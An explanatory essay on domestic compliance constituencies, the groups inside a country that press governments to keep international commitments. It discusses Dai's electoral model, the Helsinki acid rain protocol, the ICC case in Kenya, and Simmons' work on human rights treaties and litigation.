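# Domestic compliance constituencies: how courts, NGOs, legislatures, voters and industries enforce international commitments

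## What a domestic compliance constituency is

A domestic compliance constituency is a group inside a country that gains when its government keeps an international commitment and can press the government to do so. Examples could include a patients' association under a clean-air treaty, a bar association under a treaty against torture, or an exporter under a trade agreement. Political scientists took up the idea around 2000 to help explain why governments so often keep promises that no other government will enforce. The question matters for human rights, pollution and trade, and for newer pledges on climate targets and the safety of advanced AI, most of which carry no penalty from other states if broken.

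### Why other states rarely enforce a promise

Trade is the area where states police each other tolerably well, because a violation harms another state that can retaliate against the offender. If Canada puts an illegal tariff on American steel, American steelmakers lose sales at once, and the United States can respond with a tariff on a Canadian product.

A government that tortures its prisoners mostly harms its own citizens. Other states lose little, and they cannot deter it by torturing their own people. A missed climate target does harm foreigners, but the damage from one country's miss is usually small and spread across the whole world. A state that retaliated by burning more coal would harm everyone, including the countries that had kept their commitments.

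Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, collected other scholars' explanations for why states rarely retaliate against a breach. A single breach seldom harms any one state enough to justify a response. Only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and sanctions work best against weak countries. The state that retaliates may also need the offender's support later. Alter, in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?*, adds that tit-for-tat can sustain an agreement between two states but works less well among many. Yet governments do keep burdensome agreements that no central authority is likely to enforce, a puzzle that Simmons (1998) reviews in *Compliance with International Agreements*.

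Outside enforcement sometimes works. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring special equipment on the ships. Ports could then detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and Downs and colleagues cite a finding of almost perfect compliance. This kind of enforcement depends on tankers having to call at foreign ports, so it can't be used for commitments about how a state runs its prisons.

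### Signing, ratifying and pledging

When a state signs a treaty, its representative accepts the text and signals that the state means to join. Ratification is the later, formal act by which the state accepts the treaty as binding, and in many countries the legislature has to approve it first. A state may sign a treaty and never ratify it, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which it signed in 1998.

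A non-binding commitment is a declaration, target or pledge that creates no obligation under international law. One document can contain both binding and non-binding commitments. The Paris Agreement obliges each party to file a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), with an emissions target, but does not oblige the party to meet the target.

The word "binding" also gives little indication of how much a rule demands. *Legalization and World Politics*, by Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, rates agreements on how far they oblige states, how precisely they define the required conduct, and how much power they give to a third party such as a court. An agreement can score high on one and low on the others. The 1992 UN climate convention is a binding treaty, but the book describes its obligations as vague, and a vague obligation gives a campaigner or a judge little to hold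 a government to.

Governments may ratify treaties for reasons unrelated to compliance. Alter points out that a treaty's whole benefit may lie in ratification as a signal of support for a cause. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, grants that governments sometimes ratify human rights treaties as a gamble that nobody will press them very hard, but argues that the gamble typically fails because people at home with a stake in those rights take up the treaty. A treaty can also be useful at home without ratification. *Compliance Without Ratification* (Friedman 2021) examines how states draw on treaties in their domestic law without having joined them.

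### Where the term comes from, and what it leaves out

In 2000 the journal *International Organization* devoted a special issue to the spread of law in world politics. In its conclusion, *The Causes and Consequences of Legalization*, Miles Kahler argued that legalized agreements seem to have deeper roots in domestic politics than other agreements. Goldstein and colleagues, in their introduction to the issue, credit Kahler's conclusion with the discussion of "compliance (or noncompliance) constituencies". They claim that law affects compliance mainly by mobilizing individuals and groups in domestic politics.

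A compliance constituency can cross borders, but the word "domestic" narrows the idea to groups inside the country that made the promise. *Actor Configurations and Compliance Tasks in International Environmental Governance* (2014) recommends designing treaties with compliance systems that strengthen domestic compliance constituencies and let more kinds of actors report breaches.

Kahler's "noncompliance" constituency is a group inside the same country that loses from compliance and presses the government to break or weaken the commitment. Downs and colleagues found that demands from such groups were the most conspicuous cause of breaches of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Their examples include European subsidies to oilseed producers and American import quotas on sugar. They reason that a leader gives way when protected industries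 offer more political benefit than angry voters will take away, typically in a recession or after a foreign competitor's technological breakthrough.

*International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a Duck of Minerva blog post on a model by the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin, argues that an international institution's call to action helps most when the pro- and anti-compliance camps are about equal. A dominant pro-compliance camp hardly needs the help, and a badly outnumbered one will probably lose anyway. If that is right, international institutions can do little for the pro-compliance groups that most need support.

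Several other actors push governments towards compliance without being compliance constituencies. A foreign government that threatens to cut off aid, for example, may work closely with groups inside the country, but its leverage comes from outside, and it can lose interest when its own politics change.

An ordinary lobby is harder to distinguish from a compliance constituency. Suppose a cyclists' association campaigns for cleaner air to protect its members' health, and it wants exactly what a clean-air treaty requires. If it never mentions the treaty, and would have campaigned just as hard and as successfully without one, then the treaty has not helped it. It becomes a compliance constituency when it uses the commitment, for example by citing the target in court or telling voters that the minister has broken a promise to other countries. Without this distinction, the treaty would get credit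 for every clean-air campaign that succeeded in a country bound by it.

Some officials comply because they think they should. A police chief who forbids torture out of conviction needs no pressure group. Checkel contrasts accounts of compliance based on coercion and calculated self-interest with accounts based on persuasion and social learning, and accepts that both explain something. The two are hard to separate in practice, because the police chief's conviction may come from ten years of argument by a local human rights group. The concept of a compliance constituency covers the group's pressure, but not a change of mind that would have happened without it.

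### Compliance is not the same as effect

Compliance is behaviour that meets a commitment's requirements, whatever the reason for it. A commitment's effect is the difference between what a state does and what it would have done without the commitment. The two can differ widely, and *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) treats compliance and effectiveness as separate ideas.

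Suppose a treaty commits its members to cutting a pollutant by 30 percent in ten years. Country A is already closing its coal plants because gas is cheaper. It cuts the pollutant by 35 percent, as it would have done without the treaty. Country B would have cut only 5 percent without the treaty, but campaigners there cite it in every budget debate and raise the cut to 20 percent.

| | Cut without the treaty | Cut with the treaty | Meets the 30 percent target? | Effect of the treaty |
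|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 35% | 35% | Yes | None |
| Country B | 5% | 20% | No | 15 points |

Judged by the number of promises kept, state A does better than state B, even though the treaty changed only B's behavior. If B's government expects the embarrassment of breaking its promise and never joins, the treaty has a perfect compliance record but no effect.

States tend to join agreements they already meant to follow, so high compliance does not necessarily show that an agreement had any effect. Downs and colleagues raised this selection problem against what they called the managerial school, whose best-known members were the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. The managerialists had observed that states mostly comply and that punishment has little to do with it. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous texts, weak administrations and social or economic upheaval, and they recommended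 technical help, openness and better ways of settling disputes.

Downs and colleagues answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent and fifteen in one that has not. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States likewise choose which treaties to write. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1972 froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels. The United States had none under construction at the time, so complying with that part of the agreement required it to change very little.

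An observer therefore needs to know how much a treaty demands. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They also built a small model to show why depth calls for enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them. Deeper cuts bring each country larger gains, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains do. The threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

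Downs and colleagues listed domestic law among the possible means of punishment, so their result is not necessarily bad news for treaties that other states will not enforce. If the argument is right, ambitious commitments need someone to punish violations, and where foreign governments will not do it, people at home are the obvious candidates.

Their argument has gaps. Alter objects that some agreements change behaviour a good deal with little or no enforcement, because nobody gains by cheating. International air traffic rules require pilots who cross borders to know basic English and a common set of commands, which some countries might not otherwise demand. Ignoring these rules raises the chance of a crash, which is enough to deter violations. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War were also a problem for Downs and colleagues' argument. The strategic arms reduction agreement cut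 nuclear warheads by about 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. They replied, fairly but not conclusively, that nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built had it survived.

Compliance figures can also understate the effect of international law. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* argues that international law can change behaviour a great deal over time even while compliance stays low, as in Country B. States may even join a regime expecting to fall short, hoping that membership will put pressure on governments at home to adopt certain policies.

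### Four questions to ask of any group

Some groups that want a promise kept have no means of getting it kept. Four questions sort them.

1. Does the group gain from compliance? International agreements create winners and losers inside each country, which is where Dai (2005), in *Why Comply?*, starts a formal model of domestic enforcement.
2. Can it tell whether the promise is being kept? A group that cannot see a breach cannot protest against it.
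3. Can it hurt or help the government? Electoral leverage, meaning how much the group's support affects whether a government stays in office, is the plainest form. Money, strikes and bad publicity count too.
4. Has it a legal hook? This is a rule of domestic law through which someone can raise the commitment before a court or regulator. Goldstein and colleagues think international norms bite hardest when independent domestic legal systems have absorbed them.

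For prisoners' families, the answers are uneven. They have an enormous stake in a treaty against torture, but the abuse is hidden and the families have few votes. Their ability to enforce the treaty therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth question, which includes whether they have standing, the legal right to bring the case. Shoppers under a trade agreement have millions of votes, but each saves so little on a bag of sugar that hardly anyone checks whether the government is honouring the agreement. The sugar growers who oppose the agreement do check, and the answers to the same four questions explain much of their success.

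### A hard case: the firm that wants to burden its rivals

Suppose a chemical company has patented a substitute for a pollutant and lobbies for a treaty to ban the pollutant, purely because its main competitor still depends on it. Does the company belong in the same category as the patients' association?

A company that stands to profit from an international ban because it restricts a competitor counts as a compliance constituency if that competitor is in the same country. The company profits only if its own government enforces the ban, so it has good reason to watch for breaches and complain about them. Its motive doesn't matter, because the definition covers any group that gains from compliance and presses for it. Goldstein and colleagues likewise expect groups to favour or oppose legal rules according to their interests, and they note that some groups back international law to constrain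 other actors at home, including their own government.

If the competitor is abroad, the company gains instead from the foreign government's compliance and might prefer that its own government cheat. It is then not a compliance constituency at home, unless a breach at home would give the competitor's government an excuse to drop the ban too.

A company can also support one part of a treaty and oppose another, pressing for the clause that hurts its competitor while lobbying to exempt its own older plants. Its support may fade once the competitor has bought a licence for the substitute or gone out of business, because the company then has much less reason to care whether anyone enforces the ban. The patients still have an interest in enforcement because they have to breathe the air.

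## A model of how domestic groups make governments comply

In 2005 Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, modelled how compliance constituencies press a government through elections. In the model, whether the government complies depends on how much each group's votes matter to it and how well each group can tell what the government has done.

### How the model works

The contest is inside one country, among a government that wants to stay in office, a compliance constituency and an opposing constituency. Dai (2007), in *Compliance mechanisms*, a chapter of *International Institutions and National Policies*, explains why the analysis starts inside the country. Many agreements between states resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. At home, the government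 may face a quite different situation, with winners and losers who vary from country to country. That could explain why countries comply with the same treaty to different degrees.

The government moves first and chooses how far to comply. Each group learns something about this choice, though rarely everything. A power company that has to pay for a filter knows exactly what the government has required of it. People who live downwind see how hazy the sky is, but that also depends on the weather and on pollution from abroad. Each group then votes for or against the government according to how well the government seems to have served it.

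This view of voters comes from earlier work on electoral accountability, including a 1986 model by John Ferejohn. Voters in Ferejohn's model cannot watch a politician at work, so they set a standard and re-elect the politician if the results meet it. The politician knows this and works just hard enough to be re-elected.

A government deciding whether to comply first considers how its choice will affect the vote. In Dai's model, its decision reflects the electoral leverage and the information of the groups for and against compliance. A group with only one of these has little influence.

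### A simplified example

The example below uses invented numbers and is much cruder than Dai's model. Suppose a treaty requires a government to clean up its coal-fired power stations. Residents downwind gain from compliance and coal workers lose. Each group has an electoral weight, meaning the share of the vote it can swing, and a chance of noticing what the government did. A group that notices a decision against its interests votes against the government, while one that doesn't notice the decision votes as it would have anyway.

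A group's pull is its weight multiplied by its chance of noticing what the government does. The government's expected loss is the residents' pull if it defects and the coal workers' pull if it complies, so it complies when the residents' pull is larger.

| | Electoral weight | Chance of noticing | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal workers | 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Residents, no public report | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
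| Residents, with a public report | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Without a report, the government defects, even though the residents have three times as many votes as the coal workers. A public monitoring report that raises the residents' chance of noticing from 0.2 to 0.5 gives them more pull than the coal workers, so the government complies. This happens without any change in interests or any threat from a foreign government. Dai (2007), in *Conclusion*, similarly describes the influence of international institutions as indirect, working through the victims of noncompliance and domestic politics.

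The tipping point in the example is a 0.3 chance that the residents notice. A weaker report that raised their chance only to 0.25 would give them a pull of 0.075, and the government would still defect. Better monitoring can therefore have no visible effect for some time and then a sudden one. The report does much less for the coal workers because they nearly always notice already, and perfect information would raise their pull only from 0.09 to 0.10. Publicity in this example favours the group that knew less to begin with, which under many environmental treaties will be the people who benefit from the treaty.

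The example leaves out a lot. Residents who notice a breach may still base their votes on taxes or schools, and coal companies can donate to a party as well as vote against it.

### Elections can push either way

Research has not settled whether democracies keep their international commitments better than dictatorships do. Several studies conclude that elections make commitments on trade, investment and alliances more credible. But Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found in 2002 that democracies were less likely to comply with GATT rulings, and Beth Simmons found in 2000 that popular pressure made democracies less likely to keep one of their obligations to the International Monetary Fund.

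*The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai 2006) offers a way to reconcile such findings. Elections make politicians more accountable to domestic groups, but some of these groups favor compliance and others oppose it. Whether elections raise or lower compliance depends on which side has more electoral leverage and better information.

The coal example shows how this could happen. Suppose the government has its own reason to comply, such as foreign aid, worth 0.02 on the same scale. Without the monitoring report, the coal workers' pull exceeds the residents' by 0.03. A government that faces a fair and close election is subject to the full 0.03, which outweighs the aid, so it defects. A government that has half insulated itself from the voters is subject to only 0.015, which is less than the aid is worth, so it complies.

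With the report, the residents lead by 0.06. Suppose the government owns the coal mines, which gives it a reason to defect worth 0.04. The residents' lead counts for only 0.03 with the insulated government, so it defects. It counts for the full 0.06 with the government that faces a real election, so that government complies. More democracy therefore raises compliance here, although it lowers compliance in the first case.

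Democracies also differ in how well they keep their GATT and World Trade Organization commitments. Rickard argues in *Democratic Differences* that electoral competition explains some of this variation, because electoral systems shape that competition differently. For instance, a steel town in a marginal constituency may decide an election under one system and have very little influence under another.

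### The acid rain case

Dai's main illustration is the European agreement on acid rain. In the 1960s scientists began to link sulphur emissions in continental Europe to the acidification of Scandinavian lakes. European and North American governments adopted the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, but the polluting states refused to accept sulphur targets. According to Byrne's *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), Sweden and a group of like-minded states pledged in 1984 to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent, and this "30% Club" shamed the states that held back. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol turned the pledge into a binding commitment. Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and Yugoslavia did not join.

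Dai's *Introduction* to the 2007 book presents compliance with the protocol as a puzzle. Twenty-one countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. The cuts were expensive and much of the benefit went to other countries, yet by the deadline most members reported meeting the target, and some reported much deeper cuts. Fear of being caught by other members is an unlikely explanation, because the convention's monitoring programme measured only aggregate pollution and relied on each government to report its own emissions.

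Dai therefore looked for the explanation in domestic politics. The article draws on five Eurobarometer surveys from 1986 to 1995, one of which followed the 1989 European elections, and on a 1993 international survey about the environment. It also draws on studies of acid rain policy and environmental politics in Germany, France, Norway, Britain and Czechoslovakia, including work on the rise of green parties. The natural measures here are green voting for leverage and public awareness of pollution for information. Dai offers the case as an illustration of the argument. It could hardly be a decisive test, because some twenty countries are too few to separate the influence of green votes from that of wealth, fuel and industry.

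Germany fits the model well in one respect, because dying forests made the harm from air pollution visible to voters. Sprinz and Wahl (1998) describe how Germany resisted regulation of cross-border air pollution in the 1970s, then changed course in the early 1980s after an assessment of the damage at home. The decline of its forests, known as *Waldsterben*, led to strict domestic rules, and Germany then pressed for stronger cuts across the continent. But voters were reacting to the forests rather than to an international commitment, and German policy seems to have driven international policy at least as much as the reverse.

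Binder and Neumayer, in *Environmental Pressure Group Strength and Air Pollution* (2005), compared countries over time and found that stronger environmental NGOs were associated with lower concentrations of sulphur dioxide, smoke and heavy particulates. This supports the claim that domestic groups can influence governments, but it does not show that a treaty helped them do so.

Support from such groups isn't always enough, either. In 1988 twelve states declared in Sofia that they would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 30 percent by 1998, but only three did. Byrne notes that NGOs had backed this declaration heavily, whereas Scandinavian governments had led the earlier pledge on sulphur. He suggests that the states may have had little incentive to comply. Under the model, another possible reason is that the opposing constituency included many drivers, since nitrogen oxides come from cars as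 well as power stations.

### Did the protocol reduce emissions?

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, published the same year as Dai's article, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) analyzed the Helsinki Protocol using data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. They found that the countries that ratified had cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Some earlier studies had found an effect, but Ringquist and Kostadinova objected that those studies ignored the selection problem. Byrne reports that the cuts are commonly attributed to industrial decline and energy policy changes that were unrelated to the protocol.

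Later estimates have depended heavily on method. In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) used difference-in-differences to compare changes in emissions between countries that joined the protocol and those that did not, using data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. In their draft, they estimated the protocol's effect at about 3 percent a year. In the version published in 2011, they allowed each country's emissions to follow its own curved trend and found no significant effect.

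Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argues that such trends can hide a real effect. If a treaty lowers a country's emissions, a flexible curve fitted to that country will follow the drop, and the treaty will appear to have done nothing. Isaksen instead compared each ratifying country with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the country's emissions and its twin's. The study left out Germany and the countries most affected by the collapse of the Soviet Union, because upheaval there could have distorted the comparison.

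Emissions in the ratifying countries were 23 percent below those of their twins after five years and 22 percent below after ten. Isaksen's published 2020 version also concludes that the protocol cut emissions well below what they would otherwise have been.

| Study | Data | Estimated effect of the Helsinki Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Ringquist and Kostadinova | 19 European countries, 1980–1994 | None discernible |
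| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007 draft | 30 European countries, 1960–2002 | About 3 percent a year |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011 version | 30 European countries, 1960–2002 | Not significant |
| Isaksen, counting from 1980 | Worldwide data, 1970–2008 | 22 percent lower after ten years |
| Isaksen, counting from 1987 | Worldwide data, 1970–2008 | Small and not significant |

The last two rows differ only in the starting date. Isaksen counts from 1980, the protocol's baseline year, arguing that governments began to cut emissions as soon as they saw a target coming. Counting from 1987, when the protocol entered into force, makes the effect small and insignificant. The whole gap had opened by 1985, when governments signed, so Isaksen's figure may reflect the effect of the 1979 convention and the negotiations that followed it. It may also reflect selection, since Isaksen acknowledges that countries whose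 emissions were already falling may have been more inclined to ratify.

Even if the protocol had no effect, Dai's model could still be right about why some governments cut emissions more than others. Voters who want clean air can punish a government for dirty air whether or not it has signed the protocol. A strong green constituency might push a government both to ratify and to cut emissions. That pressure would explain why governments complied well even though the treaty itself had no effect.

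The acid rain case does not establish that the treaty added to the pressure on governments. In the model, it could have done so by giving groups information or leverage they would otherwise have lacked. The protocol gave everyone a simple benchmark of 30 percent for judging a government's figures. But the government supplied those figures, so residents may not have become much more likely to notice a breach. Byrne, too, counts the empowerment of domestic stakeholders among the regime's weak points. A better test would compare equally strong green constituencies in countries that ratified and countries that did not. Britain would be a good case to study because it stayed out of the 1985 protocol but joined its successor in 1994.

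### When opponents mobilise too

The coal example assumed that the monitoring report mobilized the residents but did not affect the coal workers. Stephen Chaudoin's *How Contestation Moderates the Effects of International Institutions* drops that assumption. In its model, an institution first decides whether to announce that a government is breaking its commitments. The groups for and against compliance then choose, at the same time, how hard to fight. The chance that the government complies depends on the supporters' effort relative to the opponents'.

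Such an announcement matters most when the two sides are evenly matched, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of compliance equals the supporters' share of the total effort, and the announcement doubles the supporters' effort. If the two sides started out even, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent. If the supporters already supplied nine tenths of the effort, it rises only from 90 to 95 percent, and if they supplied one tenth, from 10 to 18 percent. If the opponents also double their effort, the chance doesn't change in any of these cases.

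How strongly opponents will respond is debatable. Groups that profit from a breach are often well organised before any international body gets involved, so they may have less room to grow than supporters of compliance. But they also have little reason to fight at full strength while nobody is attacking the policy. In the coal example, if a public report led the coal workers to recruit their neighbours and double their weight to 0.2, their pull would rise to 0.18, exceeding the residents' 0.15, and the government would defect again.

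Chaudoin's evidence comes from Kenya, which in 2005 ratified the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Violence after the 2007 presidential election killed more than 1,000 people and displaced hundreds of thousands, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Lessons from Kenya*. The ICC later charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, two leading politicians from opposite sides of the violence. The charges gave them a common interest in defying the court, and they ran together in the 2013 election.

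Chatham House (2013) cited polls from that January showing a close race, with Kenyatta at 43 percent and his main rival, Raila Odinga, at 46 percent. Kenyatta won the presidency, and his alliance won a majority of seats in parliament.

Chaudoin compared Kenyatta's estimated vote share in each region with the share predicted from polls taken before the charges. The charges made little difference where his support had been very strong or very weak, but they seem to have reduced it considerably where it had been moderate. This is the pattern the model predicts, and it suggests that the court turned some Kenyans against him. But his alliance with Ruto also formed after those early polls and could have shifted votes in some regions.

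The court's opponents also campaigned, and they had an audience. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer and a co-author describe the Kenyan government's actions as an integrated backlash against the court. The government sought to rally other African states, and it mixed cooperation with condemnation to deflect accusations that it was protecting the guilty. OpenGlobalRights' *Why an anti-ICC narrative may help Kenyan leaders win votes* used a survey to argue that the message could reach beyond Kenyatta's and Ruto's own communities, the Kikuyu and Kalenjin. Almost 20 percent of respondents from other communities were concerned about sovereignty, which would be enough for a narrow majority if they all voted for the two leaders' alliance. That assumption is generous, and researchers did not trace actual votes to the message, so the argument is only about votes it might win.

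Kenya also had a compliance constituency. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Allegations of bias of the International Criminal Court against Africa* reports that in an October 2015 survey of 507 Kenyans, people who had suffered or witnessed the violence were far less likely than others to think the court was biased against Africans. But they faced unusually powerful opponents. Kenyatta and Ruto each had a large bloc of voters and risked prison if the court succeeded, whereas a minister who misses a sulphur target risks at most losing office. The Kenyan backlash is therefore probably stronger than the backlash most international commitments would provoke.

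## Treaty ratification as a tool for people claiming rights

Dai's model depends on voters, but many of the people whom human rights treaties protect, such as detainees, children and citizens of one-party states, cannot vote a government out. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argues that ratification gives people, including those without an effective vote, new ways to press for their rights at home.

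### Three ways ratification could matter

Simmons looks for a treaty's effects on the government's agenda, in the courts and in popular movements.

A government may favour a reform but never pursue it. Suppose a prime minister mildly dislikes the death penalty but doesn't want to use political capital on abolishing it. Once an abolition treaty is open for ratification, the government has to take a position, because silence now looks like opposition. The treaty's text also gives legislators who agree on reform but can't agree on a version a single proposal to weigh against the existing law. A treaty can have more effect in presidential systems, because presidents negotiate treaties even where the legislature controls most other business. These effects depend on the government sincerely favouring the treaty, and Simmons expects them to change laws more than police behaviour.

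If the government is reluctant to comply with a treaty it has ratified, people can go to court. In some countries a ratified treaty is automatically part of national law, and the Dutch constitution makes a statute void where it conflicts with a treaty. In others, including many common law countries, parliament must first pass a law to give the treaty domestic force. A judge cannot compel a determined government to obey, but defying a national court does a government more political damage than ignoring a pressure group. In 1994, a year after India ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, petitioners asked the country's Supreme Court to order the government to show what it was doing to end discrimination in family law.

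Some scholars doubt that lawsuits achieve much. Gerald Rosenberg argued that the American civil rights movement was succeeding anyway and that court victories contributed only marginally to it. Simmons sides with researchers who think that even a lost case can publicise a cause and help a movement organise.

Mobilisation is the most important of the three routes in the theory. People are more likely to organise when they value a right highly and think they have a fair chance of winning it. Ratification can raise both the perceived chance of winning and the value, the latter by introducing people to a right they hadn't thought of as theirs. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that indigenous women in Hong Kong got further with their property claims when they framed them as human rights under the women's convention. Before that, others could dismiss the dispute as a family squabble.

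Ratification can make rights claims more likely to succeed. Legislators who voted for a treaty find it awkward to oppose the law that would carry it out. The treaty also enlarges its compliance constituency by attracting allies who have little personal stake in the right itself, such as lawyers, opposition politicians who want to embarrass the government, and businesses that worry about the country's reputation abroad. Simmons describes this as a pro-rights coalition turning into a larger pro-compliance coalition.

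### The arithmetic of mobilising

The theory predicts where treaties on civil and political rights will matter most. Suppose people mobilise when the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the burden of mobilising, set here at 2. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Before ratification | After ratification | Do people mobilise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh autocracy | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 | No |
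| Transitional country | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | Only after ratification |
| Stable democracy | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 | No |

Ratification prompts people to act only in transitional countries, where the old regime has weakened and the new one hasn't settled. In an autocracy, people would gain a great deal from a right to free speech or a fair trial, and the treaty may make them want it even more, but the police will break up any protest. In a stable democracy, a protest would probably succeed, but people already have most of these rights and one more isn't worth the trouble.

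However, the value depends on the right as well as the regime. Women in a stable democracy may have full political rights and still face open discrimination at work. If they value equal treatment at 2.4 and have a 0.8 chance of success before ratification, their expected value is 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, just short of the cost. Raising the chance of success to 0.85 brings the expected value to 2.04, which exceeds the cost. A treaty on women's rights could therefore matter in a country where a treaty on free speech would add nothing.

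The example also sets the burden of mobilising at 2 everywhere, which understates it in the autocracy, where protesters risk prison. It leaves out people who oppose the rights claims, too. Simmons accepts that rights claims can provoke a conservative reaction, but doesn't include opponents in the calculation as Chaudoin does.

### The statistical tests

To address the selection problem, Simmons used the fact that ratification is an imperfect guide to a government's intentions. Some governments support a treaty but fail to ratify it because their institutions make it hard. The United States, for example, needs a two-thirds Senate vote and has to take account of the powers of its states. Other governments have little interest in the treaty but ratify it to avoid criticism once their neighbours have done so.

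Simmons used these patterns as statistical instruments to separate the effect of ratifying from the effect of being the kind of country that ratifies. An instrument here is a factor that affects whether a country ratifies but should not affect its treatment of prisoners or schoolgirls in any other way. She also controlled for each country's fixed characteristics and for events that affected the whole world in a given year, such as a UN conference.

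| Treaty | Associated with ratification | Where the link was weak or limited |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights covenant | Less interference with religious practice | Little difference to fair trials |
| Its protocol on the death penalty | Abolition of the death penalty | |
| Women's convention | Better access to schooling, jobs and reproductive health care | Weaker in states with an official religion |
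| Torture convention | Less torture | Not found in the most stable democracies and autocracies |
| Children's convention and its protocol on child soldiers | Less child labour, changes in military recruitment | Higher priority for measles vaccination in middle-income countries only |

For women's rights, the measures included the ratio of girls to boys in primary schools and the ratio of women to men in public employment. Torture was measured much more roughly, using scores that researchers had assigned to written accounts. Torture is also the harder case for the theory. Simmons (2009), in *Humane Treatment*, the book's chapter on torture, points out that governments often think torture affects their hold on power but seldom think the same of girls' schooling. It is therefore impressive that the torture results followed the predicted pattern, with the improvement in the middle group of countries.

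Simmons calls the gains marginal and says that the statistics, strictly speaking, show only correlation. *Beth Simmons's realism*, a largely admiring review in *Humanity*, makes the same point. The instruments are also open to question, because ratifications by a country's neighbours could predict both its own ratification and its improvement even if the treaty had no effect. If several neighbouring dictatorships fall within a few years, for example, the new governments may copy one another's ratifications and also stop torturing people for unrelated reasons.

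### How Israeli rights groups used the torture convention

Simmons followed the statistics with case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. In Israel, an official commission accepted in 1987 that interrogators could use moderate physical pressure on terrorism suspects. Israel ratified the torture convention in 1991, and the interrogations went on much as before. Most of the detainees were Palestinians from the occupied territories who could not vote in Israeli elections, so in Dai's model the government had little to fear from them.

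Small rights groups, including the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, took the detainees' cases to the Supreme Court. Simmons argues that the Convention against Torture gave these groups a legal basis for claiming that "moderate physical pressure" was forbidden. They could also cite the UN Committee Against Torture, which reviews how states apply the convention and concluded in 1997 that the Israeli methods amounted to torture. In 1999 the court ruled against the methods, which included violent shaking and tying detainees in painful positions.

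The judges left parliament free to authorise the methods by statute. That would have meant debating them in public, and Simmons quotes the sociologist Stanley Cohen's remark that Israel would become "the only country in the world to legislate torture". Parliament never passed such a law. The ruling shifted the political burden from the detainees, who previously had to get the methods stopped, to the government, which now had to get them approved.

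It is harder to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Simmons reads the judgment as finding a breach of the convention, but the court relied mainly on Israeli law, which gave the security service no statutory power to use these methods. The petitioners might have won on that ground alone. The court also accepted that an interrogator facing prosecution might plead necessity, and allegations of abuse continued.

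Women's groups in Japan used the women's convention to lobby parliament for equal treatment at work. A few members helped them, and Simmons suggests these members might not otherwise have taken up the cause. In Colombia, women's groups cited the same convention to demand a constitutional guarantee of basic health care. That guarantee became a crucial argument in the 2006 case that permitted abortion when the mother's life was at risk.

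Women's organisations in Japan still use the convention, with mixed results. Japanese law requires married couples to share a surname, and the UN committee on the women's convention has repeatedly criticised this. Peterson (2023) describes how the criticism gives the organisations some leverage when they lobby for reform. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2021, though the dissenting judges cited the committee's findings.

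### Do treaties need independent courts?

Litigation can help only if judges are willing to rule against the government and officials then obey, so Simmons expects it to work best where courts are most independent. This is in slight tension with the prediction that treaties on political rights matter most in transitional countries, whose courts are often corrupt or inexperienced. Simmons responds that even these courts are much less likely to do what the government wants than courts in a stable autocracy.

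Courts are central to the formal model in Powell and Staton's *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* (2009). In the model, a government decides whether to ratify a treaty against torture and whether to torture people it sees as a threat. Not ratifying damages its reputation abroad, but if it ratifies and tortures someone, the victim may sue, and an effective court will punish the government.

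A torture victim sues only if the chance that the court is effective exceeds the cost of suing divided by the amount the victim could recover. Suppose suing costs 10 and a successful case would recover 40. The victim will then sue if the chance of an effective court is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. If the chance is lower, nobody sues, and a government that feels threatened can safely ratify the treaty and keep torturing. The same government may prefer not to ratify if the chance is higher.

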